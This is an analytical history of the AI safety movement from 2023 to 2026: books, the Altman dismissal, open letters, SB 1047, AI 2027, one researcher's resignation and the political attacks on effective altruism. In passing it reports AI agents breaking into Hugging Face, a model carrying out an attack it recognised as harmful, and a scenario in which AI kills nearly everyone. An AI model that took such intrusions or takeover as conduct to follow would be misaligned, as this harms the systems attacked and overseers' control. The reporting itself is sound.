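In August 2025 Metz wrote about Lighthaven and the Secular Solstice, under a headline that called the movement a "techno-religion". In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) objected to his phrase "near-religious" and to his calling the case for AI risk "an argument based on faith". ZMD pointed out that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, puts the danger above 50% and did not get the idea from rationalist fiction. Metz knew this, having broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google in 2023, but replied that many of Hinton's students disagree and that nobody knows how to get from present systems to ones that could destroy humanity.

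ZMD also cited measurements by the evaluator METR, which found that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, going from one-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks takes 5.3 doublings, or roughly three years. Metz answered that trends slow down or stop. The objection is reasonable, but in making it Metz treated the forecast as a claim that evidence could refute, which fits badly with calling it faith.

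### The books and the film of 2025 and 2026

| Work | Access or method | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Becker, *More Everything Forever* (2025) | Close reading by a journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics | Technology as false salvation |
| Keach Hagey, *The Optimist* (2025) | More than 250 interviews, some with Altman himself | Altman's life and character |
| Karen Hao, *Empire of AI* (2025) | Three days inside OpenAI in 2019, then interviews with about 260 people, without the company's cooperation | AI companies as empires |
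| Garrison Lovely, *Obsolete* (2026) | Hundreds of conversations with researchers, campaigners and insiders | The attempt to replace human labour |
| Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, *The AI Doc* (2026) | Filmed interviews, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Whether to have hope |

In *Gods and Demons*, Hao describes effective altruism as an ideal creed for Silicon Valley and shows how its calculations work. In 2013 William MacAskill estimated that getting rich and donating could do forty times as much good as working for a charity. He assumed that the donor would pay for two charity workers, that each would work somewhere ten times as cost-effective, and that half the good the donor could have done as a charity worker would have happened anyway:

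2 × 10 / 0.5 = 40

Hao calls the numbers arbitrary. The arithmetic is correct, but if the donor's charities were no more cost-effective than the alternative, the answer would be four.

Hao also describes a countermovement, effective accelerationism or "e/acc", which began largely as a joke about effective altruism and came to treat faster technological progress as a moral duty. People nicknamed the two camps "Doomers" and "Boomers". She thinks both treat AGI as almost inevitable and want their own side to control it. This is a fair description of many people at the AI companies but a poor one of MIRI, which wants nobody to build AGI.

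Becker attacks the ideas more directly. In a favourable review, the political scientist Dave Karpf highlights Becker's objection that longtermists multiply enormous populations by made-up probabilities. Suppose 10^52 people might exist one day. A donation that raises their chance of existing by 10^−30 would be worth 10^22 lives, but if the true figure is 10^−60, it would be worth a hundred-millionth of one life. Nobody can tell two such probabilities apart. The objection is strong against arguments that rely on tiny probabilities, but most people who work on AI safety think catastrophe is far more likely than that.

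In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a review of Becker's book, Farrell (2025) compares believers in AGI to the alchemists who promised Emperor Rudolf II gold and eternal life. He grants that such visions may have helped produce real breakthroughs, much as Max Weber thought Calvinists' fear of damnation helped produce capitalism. Farrell is less reliable on the history when he writes that rationalists and longtermists founded OpenAI. Musk and Altman were neither leading rationalists nor longtermist philosophers, and their emails are full of rivalry with Google.

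Lovely is closer to the safety community, and before his book came out he asked effective altruists to order and criticise it. But he thinks their usual definition of alignment is too narrow. He argues that even if engineers can make an AI do what its makers want, the makers may want the wrong things, companies will do only as much alignment as helps them compete, and governments will race each other. He concludes that people should stop the project altogether, and is encouraged by the Nuclear Freeze campaign of the 1980s.

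Roher was about to become a father when he made *The AI Doc*, and like Chivers, he asks what sort of world his child will live in. Getting rival chief executives into one film was an achievement, but they choose their words carefully on camera, so private emails and sworn testimony are better evidence of what they do.

### Why OpenAI's board removed Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Greg Brockman, whom they had removed as chairman, resigned the same day. Microsoft offered to hire both men, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, threatened to follow them.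 Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

The directors' silence left reporters to guess why they had dismissed Altman. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, so many people assumed that believers in AI doom had staged a coup. Reuters reported that researchers had warned the board about a powerful discovery called Q*, but no later account has shown that the warning caused the dismissal.

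| Account | Main explanation | Weight given to safety beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Hagey | Directors found that Altman had misled them, and senior colleagues supplied evidence | Moderate: some of the false statements concerned safety reviews |
| Hao | Senior colleagues distrusted Altman, in a company split between Doomers and Boomers | High: the beliefs made his conduct seem a threat to humanity |
| Farrell | Sceptics on the board acted on a reported lack of candour | Low as a direct cause, high as background |
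| Law firm's review for OpenAI, 2024 | Trust between Altman and the board broke down | None: the review ruled out concerns about product safety |

Hagey gives the most specific reasons. Altman told directors that a joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the documents and found that it had approved only one. The directors also learned that Altman personally owned OpenAI's start-up fund. Honesty and safety are hard to separate in the first case, because a director who cannot trust what she hears about safety reviews has a problem even if she thinks extinction is very unlikely.

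Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit in October 2025 that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly to Altman. Much of his evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced.

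This evidence best supports Hagey's account. It counts against the idea of a sudden coup over a frightening discovery, and it fits what Hao says about Altman's colleagues. But safety beliefs help explain what the board did next. Sutskever testified that when executives warned the company would collapse without Altman, Toner replied in effect that this could be consistent with its mission. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. Few ordinary boards would accept the ruin of a company worth tens of billions of dollars, but OpenAI's charter put humanity's interests first.

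Sutskever is only one witness, and he wrote the memo to persuade. The law firm's review is also limited, because OpenAI commissioned it after Altman had won the dispute and published only a summary. The review concluded that his conduct had not required his removal. The best-supported explanation is that the directors dismissed Altman because they did not trust him, and that fear of AI made some of them more willing to act on their distrust and slower to back down.

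### Four recurring plots

The Scholar's Stage points out that journalists have to simplify both when they choose what to investigate and when they write. In coverage of AI safety, they have often simplified by fitting events to one of four plots.

Powerful people listened to the experts who warned about AI. They signed open letters, paid for research and started companies, often in ways that those experts came to regret. *Obsolete* and *The AI Doc* both draw on a different story, in which experts give a warning and nobody listens.

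Metz and Farrell prefer to tell this history as a religious story, which leaves out people who, like Hinton, came to fear AI through their own technical work. It also leaves out experiments, such as those in which Mythos 5 carried out an attack it could recognise as harmful.

Hao and Karpf emphasise billionaires' capture of the movement. Billionaires did fund it, but they did not all want the same thing. Hagey reports that shortly before Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, Thiel warned him over dinner that Yudkowsky had convinced half of the company's staff of his views. Thiel had helped fund the movement, but by then he saw it as a danger to the company.

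In the last plot, the founders caused what they feared. Hao's evidence is the safety projects that later made OpenAI's products successful. She is right about those projects, but the plot works only if it plays down Google's role.

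## Campaigners and politicians: the history in public argument, 2023 to 2026

Politicians mostly ignored both communities until ChatGPT made AI a subject of public debate. In 2023 campaigners published two open letters that brought the fear of human extinction from AI into mainstream politics. Opponents soon began using the communities' history against them, and by September 2026 US officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

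### The two letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks. Pranksters added false names, among them Xi Jinping's.

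The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so people could sign it for different reasons. Timnit Gebru and her co-authors responded that it neglected the harm AI was already doing. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought it asked for too little, and wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down all large training runs. No leading laboratory paused. Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared.

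The Center for AI Safety organised the second letter, a single sentence of 22 words, and published it on 30 May. The signatories wanted the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a "global priority" comparable to pandemics and nuclear war (Geudens, 2026, *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The letter proposed no particular law, so executives who opposed a pause could sign it, but politicians had no measure to vote on. It did show that the fear had spread far beyond rationalists.

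In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and announced the institute now known as AISI. A month earlier, *Politico* had reported that Open Philanthropy was funding AI advisers in congressional offices through a fellowship programme. The report was an early version of the charge, made again in 2026, that one donor's network was quietly steering policy.

### California's SB 1047

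In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety's political arm and the youth group Encode Justice helped sponsor. It applied to AI models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million. The bill would also have protected employees who reported dangers.

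OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some opponents wanted Congress to make the rules. Others feared that developers would stop releasing models for anyone to download, because they couldn't control what people did with the copies. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

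Each side pointed to the other's financial interests. Critics noted that Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded a company that sold AI safety tests and might profit from the law. He gave up his shares. Andreessen Horowitz's interest was more obvious, since it had invested in many AI companies.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it could give people a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He was right that training cost is a poor measure of danger, but covering small models too would have burdened the start-ups that the bill's opponents said they were defending. A year later he signed a narrower law by Wiener that relied mainly on disclosure.

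### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. In April 2025 he, Scott Alexander and three others published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, while China steals one of its models. In October 2027 an insider's warning reaches the press, and a committee has to decide whether the company should carry on. If the company carries on, AI kills nearly everyone, and if it slows down, humanity survives but a few people hold enormous power.

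A politician can follow a story like this more easily than a theorem. Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read it. The detail makes the scenario easier to read, but can also make it seem more probable than it is.

Its dates depended partly on a strong assumption about how quickly the length of the tasks AI can complete would grow. In one version of the forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, all the later ones together fit into a limited period:

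6 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months

Under one of the forecast's assumptions, AI could complete tasks of any length within five years, whether it started from tasks of one minute or one day. A pseudonymous critic, titotal, pointed out in June 2025 that this assumption determined the predicted date more than the data did. Later that year, the forecasters revised their model and changed their estimates. The criticism weakens the case for 2027 in particular, but has less bearing on whether the events could happen in the predicted order.

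### Money in elections

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's Greg Brockman and others launched a super PAC called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. A super PAC is a committee that may spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour regulation. Wang (2026) reported in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an investigation for the conservative student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, that Public First supplies most of the funds of another committee, the Jobs and Democracy PAC. On the announced figures alone, the opponents of strict regulation had about five times as much to spend.

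### Jacob Coxon's resignation

After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, staff at AI companies began to campaign. On 28 July about 1,300 employees of American AI companies asked the government, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, to slow the automation of AI research.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and code. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly, and that they were "gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt", he wrote in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduces. According to Coxon, executives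 tone down in public the fears they express in private.

He thought Anthropic understood the danger but was trapped in a race, because it did not expect anyone else to act responsibly. He suggested that fixing this might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that he called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, rather than fake.

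Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science research, agreed with Coxon in a reply and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hubinger had worked at MIRI and was lead author on the 2019 paper on deceptive alignment, so his concern predated recent events.

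By 13 September the first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, which came with a similar warning, had reached about 6 million, according to a programmer's blog post, *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). View counts overstate readership, since X includes people who scroll past. One of Coxon's later posts had 24 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, which suggests that most people who saw the first post did not read the whole thread.

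paddo thinks the message spread because colleagues confirmed it, and borrows the term "preference cascade" for what happened: people who had kept a belief to themselves admitted it once enough others had. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, puts more weight on the break-in at Hugging Face and AI's recent successes in mathematics, which had already made the public uneasy. The two explanations fit together. Earlier warnings had lacked both the recent incident and the public agreement of a senior colleague.

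Dozens of members of Congress called for action. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the thread "scary as hell", and Bernie Sanders proposed banning superintelligence. Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, a day after publishing an essay in favour of pacing AI development. They agreed about the danger but not about whether Anthropic should keep building AI. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress, while Coxon had suggested banning that kind of improvement.

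### His rationalist background

*The Wall Street Journal* soon published a profile of Coxon, which *Who is Jacob Coxon* (2026) summarises. He had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and won two medals for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad. After Cambridge he joined London's rationalist community and lived at Newspeak House, a shared house and event venue for people interested in politics and technology. He still identifies with rationalist thinking but rejects some habits common among rationalists, such as polyamory and veganism. During a walk in Berkeley, Kokotajlo had urged him to resign.

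The AI entrepreneur Ben Goertzel, who had argued with Yudkowsky on SL4 in 2000, concluded that the public had the story backwards. *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026) describes Coxon as a longtime believer in AI doom who went to work for the companies and then chose his moment. Goertzel cites Coxon's 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House and a $20,159 scholarship in 2022 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, though he concedes that the exact sum is "online gossip".

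Goertzel is right about the order of events. Coxon had met the idea years before he worked at the companies, so his fear is weak evidence that he saw something alarming inside them. He had also been at Anthropic only briefly (accounts range from six weeks to four months). *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces a reply in which the political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could reach such a definite conclusion after six weeks. But Coxon's main factual claim was that people at the companies privately fear extinction, which colleagues could confirm or deny, and several confirmed it.

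They were not all independent. Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account broadly accurate, had been on the British mathematics team with him and had quit Anthropic's safety team in August with a warning of his own. Their agreement is good evidence of what some researchers believe, but much weaker evidence that those beliefs are correct.

### Open organising and hidden coordination

The accusation in September was that a hidden network had planned the resignation as a political operation. This was more serious than saying that campaigners organise openly, as they do when they recruit signatories, brief reporters and repost each other's messages under their own names. Parker Thayer of the Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates donors, called the thread the start of a "well-funded PR operation" to help Democrats regulate AI. *Welcome to the AI doom wars* (Ough, 2026) reports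 his evidence that accounts belonging to people who warn of extinction had spread the thread in its first minutes. Some of these people shared funders, including Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donors, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, had invested in Anthropic. Musk agreed with Thayer and thought someone had long been preparing for a "psy op".

| Evidence | What it establishes |
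|---|---|
| *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview 18 minutes before the thread | Coxon had arranged publicity with a newspaper |
| Three AI policy accounts reposted him within 15 minutes | They reacted fast, and he may have told them beforehand |
| Kokotajlo encouraged him to resign, and appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day | A campaigner influenced his decision and may have known the date |
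| Coxon had received a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation in 2022 | He had an earlier link to a major safety donor |
| Moskovitz and Tallinn fund safety groups and own shares in Anthropic | They have interests on both sides |

Lambert, who studies language models and considers extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, calls this "opportunistic media coordination" rather than a mass political campaign. He suspects, but has no messages to prove, that Coxon asked safety groups for help in group chats on the day, which he regards as normal practice. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026), who disagrees with Lambert about nearly everything else, also sees an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation.

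None of the evidence shows that a donor paid him to resign, that anyone wrote his posts for him, or that a political party knew of the plan. The investment in Anthropic also fits the accusation badly, because a shareholder hoping for a successful stock market launch would gain little from an employee who called the company reckless and suggested banning its main line of work. From outside, a preference cascade looks much like an orchestrated campaign, because in both cases many people suddenly make the same point.

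Thayer found it suspiciously "fortuitous" that the thread appeared so close to radical AI legislation. Coincidences of this kind are common when a subject is busy. Suppose that 40 notable AI bills, hearings and letters a year fall on random dates. The chance that at least one of them comes within a week of any given day is

1 − e^(−40 × 14/365) ≈ 78%.

Sanders, moreover, had been drafting his bill before the thread appeared.

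Wang made the broadest claim, that effective altruists had made a "premeditated effort" to win support for a slowdown. He focused on *Pacing the Frontier*, which two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise. One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has used the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and was a director of a grantmaker that received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. The other, Steven Adler, worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC. Encode, which sponsored SB 1047 under its earlier name, has support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

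These ties are real, but most of them are weak evidence of a plot. The Future Fund collapsed in 2022, two years before Hedley took the directorship. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so it is unlikely to be part of a conspiracy against it. Hedley and Adler had both worked at OpenAI, which could explain their interest in the subject without any donor. Wang also notes that Anthropic ranks high among the contributors to two congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, who introduced AI bills on 23 July. But federal law bars companies from giving to candidates directly, so such rankings count money from employees and committees.

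The letter named the two non-profits that supported it, and Encode lists its funders. Wang could reconstruct the network because its members had published most of it. The evidence therefore suggests that people with shared friends and donors organised openly and did some preparation for the press in private. It does not support the claim that a concealed operation directed Coxon or 1,300 employees. Secret messages would be the right kind of evidence for that claim, and some could still come to light, as they did in the lawsuit over OpenAI.

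### The government's campaign against effective altruism

Officials were quarrelling with Anthropic before most people had heard of Coxon. In February 2026 the company refused to lift certain limits on the military's use of Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused it of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to coerce the military. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a hoax, and that his adviser David Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted rules harmful to American competitiveness. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes how the administration's memes cast effective altruists as the enemy.

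*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that a memo by an outside political adviser to Trump then circulated in the White House. The adviser wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", and named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. The memo also covers abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Sam Bankman-Fried, but does not tie any of them directly to Amodei.

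It exaggerates Amodei's role. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started effective altruism at Oxford in 2009. But Amodei had close ties to Open Philanthropy and to Holden Karnofsky, who later married his sister Daniela. Anthropic's replies reject the label without addressing these ties. Daniela Amodei has said of effective altruism, "I don't identify with that terminology", and an early employee called it "not a theme of the organization".

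The administration also argued on policy grounds that stricter rules might let China overtake the United States. That argument deserves an answer regardless of one's views on shrimp welfare. Forlini also cites a fear that slower AI development would hurt the stock market, and describes the attacks as an attempt to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation. Effective altruism also has critics outside Trump's party. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

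Peter Singer, the philosopher whose essay on a drowning child helped inspire effective altruism, answered the officials in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (Singer 2026). He cites $1.4 billion that donors have directed to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 a life. He contrasts this with the administration's cuts to foreign aid, which he blames for hundreds of thousands of deaths.

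This is a good defence of the movement's character, but malaria nets have no bearing on whether its views about AI are sound. On AI, Singer points to the hacking incidents of 2026 and argues that effective altruists had warned for a decade that AI might not do what people wanted. The incidents support that general warning. But Singer weakens his case by defining misaligned AI as AI that tends to want to destroy humanity, because the argument he is defending doesn't depend on AI wanting that.

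### Doubts from other directions

Sacks thinks that effective altruists obstruct the technology industry, but critics on the left think they flatter its owners. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, an article in *The New Republic*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth. Both sides can find examples, because donors with technology fortunes have funded both AI companies and campaigns to restrain them.

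Josh Marshall became uneasy when he learned that Coxon had spent his formative years among London's rationalists. He wrote at Talking Points Memo that finding so many people who fear AI in that world gave him "a lot of pause", though he admitted that he lacked the knowledge to judge the danger himself. His unease is reasonable for someone who has to rely on other people's judgment, because the views of people who learned from the same teachers are not independent.

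In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that technology companies have been allowed to set the terms of the debate by cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand. He was dismayed that reporters rarely asked where Coxon's and Hubinger's beliefs came from. When Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express astonishment.

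Ball is right about the interviewing, because a person can be an expert at training models and have no special skill at forecasting extinction. But his account fails as a history of the idea, because Wiener and Good described the danger decades before there was an AI industry, and Yudkowsky developed the idea outside the industry. Companies have also behaved less consistently than one would expect if they were imposing a story. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement in 2023, but both companies opposed SB 1047 a year later. Nvidia's Jensen Huang called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. Musk signed the letter for a pause and supported SB 1047, but later saw Coxon's thread as a psychological operation.

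Rao argues that effective altruists readily move an estimate from 80% to 60% but find it much harder to doubt the framework that produced the number. Both Hubinger's figure of more than 10% and a confident estimate near zero are open to this criticism.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who also fear AI. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. The essay appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine of the Center for AI Safety, which had gathered signatures for the extinction statement. Hendrycks, the center's director, wrote in the magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to fill the universe with blissful machines. Officials who speak of a single doomer network overlook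 this disagreement.

The financial records support Williams's charge of closeness. Examples include Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board and the pledges of Anthropic's founders. But these ties have not prevented criticism, since Moskovitz has money in Anthropic and also funds MIRI, which wants to stop the work Anthropic does.
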